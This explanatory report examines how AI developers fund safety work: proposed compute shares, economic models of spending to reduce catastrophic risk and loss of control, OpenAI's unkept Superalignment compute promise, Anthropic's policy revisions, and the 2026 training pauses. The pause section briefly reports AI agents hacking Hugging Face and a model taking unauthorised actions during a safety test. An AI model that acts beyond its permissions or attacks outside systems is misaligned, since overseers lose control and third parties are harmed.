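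Their preferred long-term rule is a risk ceiling, such as less than 1 percent existential risk per month, with outside assessors judging whether a company is below it. A company that stayed at that ceiling for a year would still run about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). They admit that such assessments are subjective, which makes this rule more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than a compute share would be.

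In November Dean and Larsen added a reallocation to their example of a compute disclosure:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Research and development with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |

Safety research would still get only 11 percent of all compute, but its share of R&D compute would rise from about 6 percent to 37 percent, slightly more than the third that Bengio and colleagues wanted. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They expect the delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

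#### What the shares would mean for a $10 billion budget

The next table applies the main percentages to a developer that spends $10 billion a year on R&D. The last column estimates the pace of capability research using Gan's square-root rule, treating the whole budget as if it were compute. The developer starts by spending 6 percent on safety and takes all the extra safety money from capability research.

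| Safety share | Origin of the figure | Safety spending | Left for capabilities | Pace of capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Anthropic's estimate for a week in July 2026 | $0.6 billion | $9.4 billion | 100% |
| 20% | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | $2.0 billion | $8.0 billion | 92% |
| 25% | ptd's proposal | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | 89% |
| 33% | Bengio and colleagues' call in 2024 | $3.3 billion | $6.7 billion | 84% |

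At a budget of 33 percent, capability work that used to take six months would take about seven. The delay is smaller than the percentage suggests, but if Amodei is right that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, a developer that accepted it alone could lose its lead within a couple of years.

The original figures apply to different totals. OpenAI's 20 percent was a share of the compute it had secured by 2023, so later purchases didn't increase it. The 25 percent in the plan by Lifland and colleagues is a share of all the developer's compute. If half of that compute goes to R&D, the plan's share equals 50 percent of R&D compute. A developer that announces a percentage without naming the total has therefore made only a weak commitment.

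### How much would society pay?

One can base the budget on what people should be willing to pay to reduce the danger from AI, rather than choosing a share and defending it. The best-known attempt is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones notes that the United States in effect spent about 4 percent of GDP, through lost economic activity, to limit Covid-19, which posed a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. Many experts consider the risk from AI at least as large.

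His baseline calculation works like this:

1. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
2. Suppose the danger arrives in ten years. A 40-year-old who now has 40 years left will then have 30, so the value falls to $7.5 million. After discounting, it is about 120 years' worth of consumption.
3. If nobody spends anything, the chance of extinction is 1 percent. The expected loss is 1 percent of 120, or 1.2 years of income per person.
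4. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, so removing that half is worth 0.6 years of income.
5. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk. Over ten years, this imperfect effectiveness reduces the answer by 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2.
6. The best budget is therefore about 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40 percent of GDP in each of the ten years.

Jones warns that the shortcut is inaccurate for such large amounts. People who have given up that much income miss each further dollar more, and each further dollar also removes less risk. When he solves the full equation, the answer is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which reduces the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He then changes one assumption at a time:

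| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

The baseline gives no weight to future generations, so it doesn't depend on the disputed question of what we owe people who may never exist.

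The best budget is zero when the effectiveness of spending multiplied by the value of removing the risk is less than 1. In the baseline, the product is (0.5 × 10) × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent, the product would be 0.3, and even the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit. Jones ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

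The average depends on the ranges he chose, and almost no evidence supports the range for effectiveness. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove half of the risk, a tenth or none. This uncertainty matters more than uncertainty about the value of a life, which economists have at least tried to measure.

Growiec and Prettner report a similarly large figure. Even with the very low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and well-known sceptic of extinction risk, they find that a planner acting in society's best interest would pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payments have removed the risk completely, which no safety researcher can guarantee. Their figure is therefore the most that people should pay to eliminate the risk with certainty.

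*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that work like this assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and ignores its incentives to help or harm them. If some misaligned systems would do better by cooperating, the risk is lower than proponents of this work think, and if it is low enough, the best budget in Jones's model is zero. But Jones also counts the danger of terrorists using AI to make a virus, and the objection doesn't apply to that.

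These calculations are for a whole society, so they can't be used to set one developer's budget. At $85,000 per person, American GDP is about $29 trillion, so even 1 percent is $290 billion a year, nearly ninety times the largest safety budget in the $10 billion example. Safety researchers couldn't usefully spend that much soon. Some of the sacrifice might instead take the form of slower development, much as most of the "spending" on Covid-19 was economic activity that people gave up. The calculation does support the claim that society should want far more safety work than developers will fund for profit, unless the risk is tiny or the work is hopeless. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research.

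### Should the compute come from customers or from capability research?

A developer that devotes a larger share of its compute to safety has to take it from capability research or from serving customers. Gan models this choice during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, with 50 percent of compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers, the period lasts 18 months. Catastrophe in the model means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

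Each month carries some danger from operating a model that might escape control, and each gain in capability carries some danger of its own. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. If H is the total danger accumulated over the period, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

A regulator tries to make H as small as possible within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

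In the baseline, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. If the developer raises the safety share to a constant 14.8 percent and takes all the extra compute from customers, the probability falls to about 58 percent. A better plan requires the same total sacrifice from customers but takes most of it early. The safety share starts at more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Under this plan, the probability falls to 51 percent, and no model arrives late. Customers lose less by giving up a share of compute early because there is less compute then and the models are weaker. Knowledge gained early also helps protect against the danger, nearly all of which is still to come.

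When full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent. This looks like a much smaller benefit, but it is the same result in different terms. H falls by a little under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The model therefore doesn't help to settle how dangerous AI is. It estimates how much of a given danger a safety budget would remove, and that estimate depends on several assumptions:

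- Safety research works well. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, a judgement based on an example from the AI Futures Project.
- Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share.
- Knowledge stays useful as models become more capable.
- The danger ends when the takeoff period does. In a variant where it continues, a plan with fixed shares leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.
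- One developer obeys the regulator. Rivals appear only indirectly, through the 12-month limit on delays.

#### Why the answer can change

In the baseline, moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety reduces the danger by 25 percent more than moving a point from customers, because researchers also get more time before each new capability arrives. But it delays the end of the period by about three days. Gan assumes that when the period ends, customers receive all the compute that capability research no longer needs, which raises their share to 95 percent, so even a short delay deprives them of a lot of compute. On these assumptions, the compute for safety should come from customers' share.

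Customers lose less from the delay if much of the freed compute can't serve them, perhaps because the developer designed it for training. Capability research becomes the less harmful source when customers could use less than 63.5 percent of the compute after the period ends, or when the sacrifice is large. Once customers have given up about 30 percent of their services, they have so little compute left that each further percentage point hurts them badly.

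The right budget also depends on how a developer currently divides its compute. If capability research already uses more than 64 percent, moving one percentage point from it to safety causes so little delay that the move should be worthwhile whatever happens afterwards. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability work rather than from customers, whose usage it already rations. That is plausible, but capability research's share could still be below 64 percent, because the 73 percent includes free users and internal use.

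A developer that relies on the mixed justification would find this conclusion hard to accept because its position at the frontier depends on capability research. It would rather disappoint customers or keep safety research at its current level than cut capability research. If Gan is right about Anthropic, the way to get more safety work at the least loss to society is also the one that a developer in a race will resist most.

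### Problems with fixed shares

The most obvious problem with a fixed safety share is that it doesn't account for timing. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 58 percent with a constant share and 51 percent with a share that starts high and falls, although customers give up the same amount in both cases. ptd proposes the opposite, a share that rises with capability.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether early research will still be useful later. If methods that work on today's models also work on much stronger ones, developers should do the research as soon as possible. If researchers can learn what matters only by studying the stronger models, as Anthropic argued in 2023, developers should save more of the effort for later. In Gan's model, the share for safety research should rise relative to the share that serves customers only if safety research becomes more than three times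 as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough. Neither side has good evidence on how fast the productivity of safety research will change.

#### Relabelling

A developer can also meet a spending target without doing any new safety work. Suppose it spends $600 million of its $10 billion R&D budget on research that is purely about safety, and $1.9 billion on making models more reliable, which helps both safety and sales. If it counts both amounts as safety spending, safety's share of the budget rises from 6 to 25 percent.

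Dean and Larsen think that this can happen without any intent to deceive. Managers with a target to meet tend to classify borderline cases in whatever way helps them meet it. Besides their strict definition, they suggest that developers publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from work not counted as capabilities. Lifland and colleagues would have developers publish nearly all the code and results from the compute they are required to use for safety. A company is unlikely to put a valuable capability project in a category where its rivals can read the work. But some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as methods for getting past safeguards, and companies could hide capability projects under the exceptions made for it. Outsiders would still have to confirm how the compute was used, which Lifland considers necessary for nearly any limit on AI research.

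#### Waste and a shortage of researchers

A share that is too high pays for bad research. If a developer has only $1.5 billion worth of good safety projects and must spend $2.5 billion, the last billion will go to weak experiments that use a lot of chips. The developer could save the money for a year with more good projects, but it can't save compute, because unused chip time is lost. It could lend the spare compute to university researchers, who often have ideas they can't afford to test.

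The problem is worse when the total is growing quickly. If Anthropic's R&D compute grew fourfold in a year, as its compute spending has, and the safety share went from 6 to 25 percent, its safety compute would increase almost seventeenfold. Even if it doubled its safety staff, each researcher would have to find good uses for about eight times as much compute. AI agents could use some of it, as in the experiment where nine copies of Claude worked on a problem with a measurable score. They are less likely to help decide which problems are worth working on, and experienced researchers take years to train. A target that rose by a few percentage points each year would give a developer time to hire people and find out whether the extra money was helping.

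#### Spending and results

Safety grows more slowly than the budget for it. By Gan's formula, raising the safety share from 5 to 20 percent makes learning only 50 percent faster. If nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, the same increase would make it just 10 percent faster, and slowing capability research would be a more efficient way to reduce the danger. Both figures come from assumptions, because nobody has measured how much a typical safety project reduces the risk of catastrophe.

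Some of the most valuable precautions might not appear in a safety share. Lifland and colleagues imagine developers agreeing to use safer AI algorithms that are ten times less efficient. The developers would record this large sacrifice as ordinary R&D, so their safety shares wouldn't change, but they would get credit for it under a risk ceiling.

A fixed share is still useful for basic safety research, because nobody can estimate the returns on such research well enough to apply the return rule, and the research may do nothing to bring the next model below a risk ceiling. A fixed share also gives a safety team a definite figure to cite when managers want its chips for a training run. The most sensible arrangement is probably a modest minimum share for research, evaluation budgets based on the cost of required tests, and a risk ceiling that determines whether the developer may release the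 model.

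## What happened to safety budgets when compute, time or money ran short?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fixed share of its compute to safety research, and ten months later it closed the team it had created to lead the work. This is the best-documented case of a safety budget under pressure, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI said that work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would get "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute, so the plan depended on chips more than most safety research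 does.

OpenAI justified the promise as a public duty. It warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and it considered making other companies' models safer an important part of the work. It didn't mention revenue. But the announcement was also a job advertisement, and a fifth of the company's compute would have appealed to researchers used to waiting for chips. OpenAI therefore also had a commercial reason to make the promise, but that reason became weaker once the researchers had joined.

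#### What the team received

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company's Superalignment team never received anything close to that share, citing six people familiar with the team. OpenAI's researchers could request extra chips, known as flex compute, between the quarterly budget meetings. Senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, even though the team was far below its promised share. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

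The team also lost its most powerful supporter. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, the staff rebelled, and Altman returned. Sutskever never went back to work, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after that. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean Sutskever's absence worsened the shortage but did not cause it.

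Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate in September that the team's leaders and many key researchers had left after struggling to get the resources they needed. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's criticism by promising rigorous testing and a greater emphasis on the models OpenAI was developing. That kind of safety work is easier to justify commercially because it can improve the next product.

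In 2026 a New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If the team had 2 percent of the company's chips, for example, and these older chips were a third as fast as the others, it would have had about 0.7 percent of the computing power.

#### What the promise covered

In the summer of 2024, five senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, asking how it was dedicating 20 percent of its compute to safety research or, if it wasn't, what percentage it was dedicating. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), the company answered that it would continue to uphold its 20 percent promise over multiple years. Altman added in a post, reproduced by NDTV, that at least 20 percent would go to safety efforts "across the entire company".

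Altman's version of the promise is broader than the original. In 2023 OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so critics go too far if they assume that the Superalignment team was entitled to the whole 20 percent. But the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described making ChatGPT safer and reducing misuse and bias as separate work, which Altman's wording would include. He also left out "secured to date", which made the promise sound more generous, because a fifth of all compute is much more than a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

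Even the original amount was unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Suppose that OpenAI's total compute tripled every year. The promised compute, as a share of all the compute OpenAI had in each year, would have been:

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
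|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Under the last interpretation, a team that got 1 or 2 percent in its first year had received everything it was due, and OpenAI could not have broken the promise before July 2027. Even under the most generous interpretation, safety would have had less than 1 percent of the company's compute by the fourth year.

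The main weakness was that nobody outside senior management could enforce the promise or tell whether OpenAI was keeping it. The company published no regular figures. The managers who refused the team's requests also had to find chips for other research and for products, and they faced no obvious consequences for refusing. An annual minimum in chip-hours, confirmed by an auditor, would have been much harder to ignore. OpenAI would probably have promised less compute on those terms, though the team might have received more than it did.

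### Shorter tests and more closures

Time for testing also became scarce. OpenAI reportedly safety-tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in just one week, according to The Decoder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to assess OpenAI's new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises that report, compares this with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some researchers inside the company said it was no longer testing rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that testers had fewer resources as well as less time, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

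OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests on nearly finished models. This is a reasonable defence of some of the cuts. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system has since done in a day or two what took its bug bounties weeks or months. OpenAI also released models more often in 2025 than in 2023, so it could hardly have spent six months testing each. But customers use the finished model, and the last stage of training could add a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard. There is also no automated substitute yet for the slow tests that measure what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

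OpenAI disbanded another team, the mission alignment team, in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". This closure is much weaker evidence of a cut than the end of the Superalignment team, because the group was very small and existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit. The deletion doesn't show that OpenAI spent less on safety, though it leaves staff with one less commitment to cite when they ask for chips.

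According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety, and that the company would continue to run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". Altman had the most influence over the budget, but his vague commitment was a poor guide to what the company would do that summer.

### When money was short

Since 2023, frontier developers have mostly been short of chips and time. Two older episodes give a better idea of what happens when a company needs cash or wants to cut costs.

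In 2019 OpenAI needed money, and Microsoft agreed to invest. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, considered the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival his most important safety demand in the deal. According to Tech Brew's summary of his notes, he discovered as the deal closed that OpenAI had given Microsoft the power to veto any merger with such a rival. The promise remained in the Charter, but OpenAI could no longer keep it without the consent of an investor that wanted a return. No safety budget shrank as a result, but the episode is a clear example of a company giving up a duty in order to raise money.

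Large technology firms cut their ethics teams during company-wide layoffs in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft reduced its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven, then laid off the rest in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, shortly after Musk bought the company. These teams mainly worked on problems such as bias and product design, and usually advised product managers who were free to ignore them. A company could therefore close such a team to save money without delaying a release.

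### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set conditions for model development rather than a safety budget. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic said it would pause if it could not introduce them in time.

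The policy did lead to spending. Anthropic (2026) says it led the company to develop increasingly accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company needed them to meet its third safety level, which it activated in May 2025, and it describes the costs as reasonable. A safety team that asked for classifiers could tell product managers that a new model would be delayed without them. The Superalignment team could not make this argument, because no product depended on its research.

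#### What changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, identify several changes:

- Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause whenever it can't keep risks at an acceptable level.
- It now recommends some of the most demanding safeguards to the whole industry instead of promising to adopt them alone. One example is security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights.
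- It no longer promises to make a detailed case that it has reduced the risks once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.
- It will publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.
- It will publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, but the goals are not binding.
- It will try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

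The revision reduced what Anthropic might have to spend, or give up, in the future. It didn't cut current spending, because the company kept its existing safeguards.

#### The reasons for the change

Anthropic gave two reasons. First, its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and stronger models are usually available by the time such a trial ends. Second, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

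The other reasons concern politics and competition. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they moved slowly and increasingly favoured economic growth. If Anthropic paused while others continued, it might fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic used this mixed justification to loosen a promise it had originally justified by the danger to the public. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reports.

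These reasons don't all support the same change. Ambiguous thresholds and impossible safeguards are good reasons to write better thresholds and more realistic safeguards, but a company can do both and still promise to pause when it considers the risk unacceptable. The argument from competition does require dropping that promise, if a pause would only help less careful developers.

Williams and Freund add a less obvious argument for the revision. Anthropic had an incentive to decide that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have meant expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing those consequences might make its risk assessments more honest, but it also removes much of the pressure to reduce the risk.

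#### The criticism

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the revision. They worried that it would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would use it as an excuse to weaken their own. They became more positive after studying it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

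They also point out that the old promise was never absolute. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader and covered any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote. Many people believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them, so their loss of trust is understandable even if the company followed its own text.

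Their most useful suggestion for safety budgets is that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap. The company could afford such a minimum whatever its competitors did, and outsiders could check it more easily than a judgement about catastrophic risk. Without a minimum, Anthropic can meet its easier goals and postpone the rest. It has made progress on at least one goal, the automated red-teaming system, but that project also saves time and makes a commercial product safer to sell, so it would probably have received money anyway.

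Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Its version history lists changes in April and May, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, making five versions in less than five months. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many changes, which makes them easy to see, but a team can't plan several years of research around rules that change so often.

The revision also came three days before President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In one week the company gave up a promise that might have made it fall behind other frontier developers, but kept two contractual limits and lost a large customer as a result. The expected public-sector revenue it lost was tiny compared with its total revenue, so Anthropic may have kept the limits simply because it could afford to.

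### Training pauses in 2026

According to Semafor, around the time of the revision the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without input from regulators. By the end of the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed down, though only for a few weeks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the August pause, which Forlini (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models improve by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. The company made these decisions after its agents hacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical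 cyberattack capabilities.

The company also stopped its frontier models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters until it had secured each type of work. It wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. The new monitoring adds a continuing overhead of about 20 percent. OpenAI could count the monitoring towards the promised fifth of its compute under Altman's broad wording from 2024, but probably not under the 2023 wording.

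Safety research at OpenAI briefly had an advantage in getting compute. Many research jobs on Astra had to stop until the company could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first. Two years earlier, the Superalignment team had been in almost the opposite position.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one of the incidents that led to the pause, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. If each costs the company $1 million a year, as in the earlier example of research staff, this shifted about $150 million a year from products to its safety budget.

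Neither company gave profit as its main reason for the pauses, but both had commercial reasons for caution. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Nolan suggests they were competing to appear more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable limits on the whole industry instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

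Safety teams have also grown without an incident to prompt it. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of advanced AI wrote that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far that year. The team nearly doubled in less than two years, including the months when OpenAI's Superalignment team was losing its argument over chips. Google could pay for this growth from advertising profits, which OpenAI did not have. The percentages don't show how large the team was, how much compute it received or whether the rest of Google DeepMind was growing faster.

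### Comparing the cases

The table compares six decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The entries for justification and leadership are judgements, because companies rarely explain these decisions in full.

| Case | Main justification | Pressure | Senior leaders | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% promise, 2023 | Public duty | Scarce chips | Main supporter lost power | No | Team received far less, then closed |
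| OpenAI's test periods, 2024–25 | Public duty | Rivals' releases | Accepted faster tests | Only through leaks | Months became days |
| Anthropic's weapons safeguards, 2025 | Public duty | Moderate cost | Supportive | Partly | Adopted and kept |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Duty, then mixed | Rivals' progress | Withdrew their own promise | Text yes, risk judgements no | Dropped |
| OpenAI's training pause, 2026 | Duty and commercial | Race, planned share offering | Supportive | Partly | At least two weeks |
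| Anthropic's training pause, 2026 | Duty and commercial | Race, planned share offering | Supportive | Partly | Several weeks |

Appealing to public duty didn't reliably protect safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited it to justify promises that they later broke, narrowed or withdrew, but Anthropic also cited it to justify safeguards that it paid for and kept. How safety spending was connected to the rest of the business seems to have mattered more. Anthropic's own rules prevented it from releasing certain models without the weapons safeguards, so the people who wanted to sell those models also needed the safety team to succeed. Senior managers supported the 2026 pauses because something had already gone wrong in public.

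Revenue pressure is harder to judge because none of the six decisions came from a company that was running out of cash. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while its revenue was growing extremely fast. It was short of time ahead of its competitors, not money. More revenue might pay for more safety researchers, but it doesn't extend a company's lead if every rival is growing too.

Losing Sutskever hurt the Superalignment team, which suggests that a safety budget shouldn't depend on one executive. But stable leadership didn't preserve Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company removed while the founders who published its policy in 2023 were still in charge. OpenAI's decisions also varied under Altman, who ran the company both when it refused chips to its safety team and when it stopped training for two weeks.

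Outsiders could check Anthropic's promise more easily than OpenAI's because they could compare published versions of the policy. Publishing the policy didn't prevent Anthropic from withdrawing the promise, but critics noticed the change immediately and Anthropic had to defend it. Outsiders learned how little compute OpenAI's Superalignment team had only through anonymous sources, and two years later people were still arguing about what OpenAI had promised. No developer has yet made a safety spending promise that an independent auditor could check and a court could enforce, so these cases can't show how well such a promise would work.

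Six cases are also too few to isolate the effect of the justification. Even four yes-or-no features (a duty-based reason, heavy pressure, a supportive leader and a promise that outsiders can check) produce 16 possible combinations. Four cases relied mainly on duty, and none relied on commercial returns alone. The two with the strongest commercial reasons both followed hacking incidents, so it is impossible to tell whether the money, the danger or the publicity made the difference. The decisions weren't independent either, because the companies watch each other closely, and Anthropic's pause came to light about two weeks after OpenAI's.

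Developers invoke duty mostly for safety work that loses money, since they have little need to invoke it for a refusal filter that banks will pay for. Work that loses money is more likely to lose its funding whatever reason anyone gives for it, so comparing duty-based projects with commercial ones would make duty look less effective at protecting budgets than it is. Experiments can avoid this bias by giving people different reasons for the same spending, but they usually involve much smaller sacrifices than delaying a frontier model.

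The known cases are also an unusual sample. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, and they talked after a public promise and two prominent resignations had drawn attention to the team. A developer that had made no public promise could have halved its safety compute without outsiders noticing, and reporters would have had little reason to cover one that quietly kept a generous budget.

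## Does the reason given change how well spending is supported?

Employees who want their company to spend money on a social cause usually argue that the spending will be profitable. Some research suggests that moral arguments persuade managers more than financial ones do, especially when they match the company's stated values. But most of this research concerns diversity, environmental or charitable programmes, and it usually measures initial support for the spending, not whether the company keeps funding the programme in a bad year.

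### Pitches to managers

The management scholar Scott Sonenshein reported in 2006 that employees who talk about social responsibility at work tend to emphasise its economic side and play down its moral side. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007), they do this most with people who outrank them or care less about it.

*The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) tested how employees' language influences managers, using three surveys and one experiment in which participants responded to an invented workplace situation. Moral language influenced managers most, particularly when the employee connected it to the company's values or mission. It seemed to work because managers expected to feel guilty if they did nothing, not because it inspired them to do good. In earlier slides, Mayer (2016) summarised five studies and reported that the business case had no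 effect.

More than 400 American employees reported whether they had ever urged their employer to take a stand on a social or environmental issue, and about half had, according to CleanLink. A pitch counted as successful if managers made some effort to address the issue. These answers depend on people's memories of their own arguments, and some employees may have used moral language because they knew their manager was sympathetic. The experiment avoids that problem, but managers give up nothing when they approve an imaginary proposal.

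A safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI could easily justify a request for chips by citing the company's stated mission. A team that wants the same chips for a training run could do the same if its managers believe that staying at the frontier also serves the mission. Moral language may therefore give safety staff less of an advantage at these companies than at an ordinary manufacturer.

### Executives who already think responsibility pays

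Sebastian Hafenbrädl and Daniel Waeger studied why executives believe the business case for social responsibility and whether that belief makes them spend more. In an earlier version of the research, *With Strings Attached* (2015), they gave respondents real data from a rating agency on 183 large companies.

Research co-written by Hafenbrädl found that executives who idealise the market economy tend to believe that responsible companies earn more. But these executives also tend to be less interested in paying for responsible projects, because they feel less of the moral outrage that such projects are meant to address, according to a Stanford Social Innovation Review account of four studies. IESE Insight, published by Hafenbrädl's business school, also gives a lack of moral emotions as the reason.

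This finding suggests that more proof of profitability would persuade fewer executives than advocates hope, because many already believe the spending is profitable and still don't fund it. It mainly describes a type of executive, so it doesn't show that hearing a commercial argument makes anyone less willing to spend.

### Effects on the people a company wants to hire

Georgeac and Rattan (2023), in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, examined the reasons that large American companies give for valuing diversity. About 80 percent offered a business reason and less than 5 percent a reason based on fairness, according to Carrier Management. Georgeac and Rattan then ran five experiments in which people read different reasons from fictional companies:

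| Participants | Number | Effect of the business reason |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ professionals | 151 | Expected to belong less, and found the company less attractive, than with a fairness reason |
| Job seekers in science and technology | 371 | Similar effect among women, none among men |
| Women in science and technology | 509 | Similar effect, which worry about how the company would see their group helped to explain |
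| African American students | 480 | Expected to belong less than with a fairness reason or no reason |
| African American students and white participants | 1,019 | Repeated the effect on African American students with a smaller change in wording |

The effects were modest. Wellable puts the average drop in expected belonging at 11 percent compared with a moral reason. The companies were fictional, so the experiments don't show whether anyone would turn down a real job.

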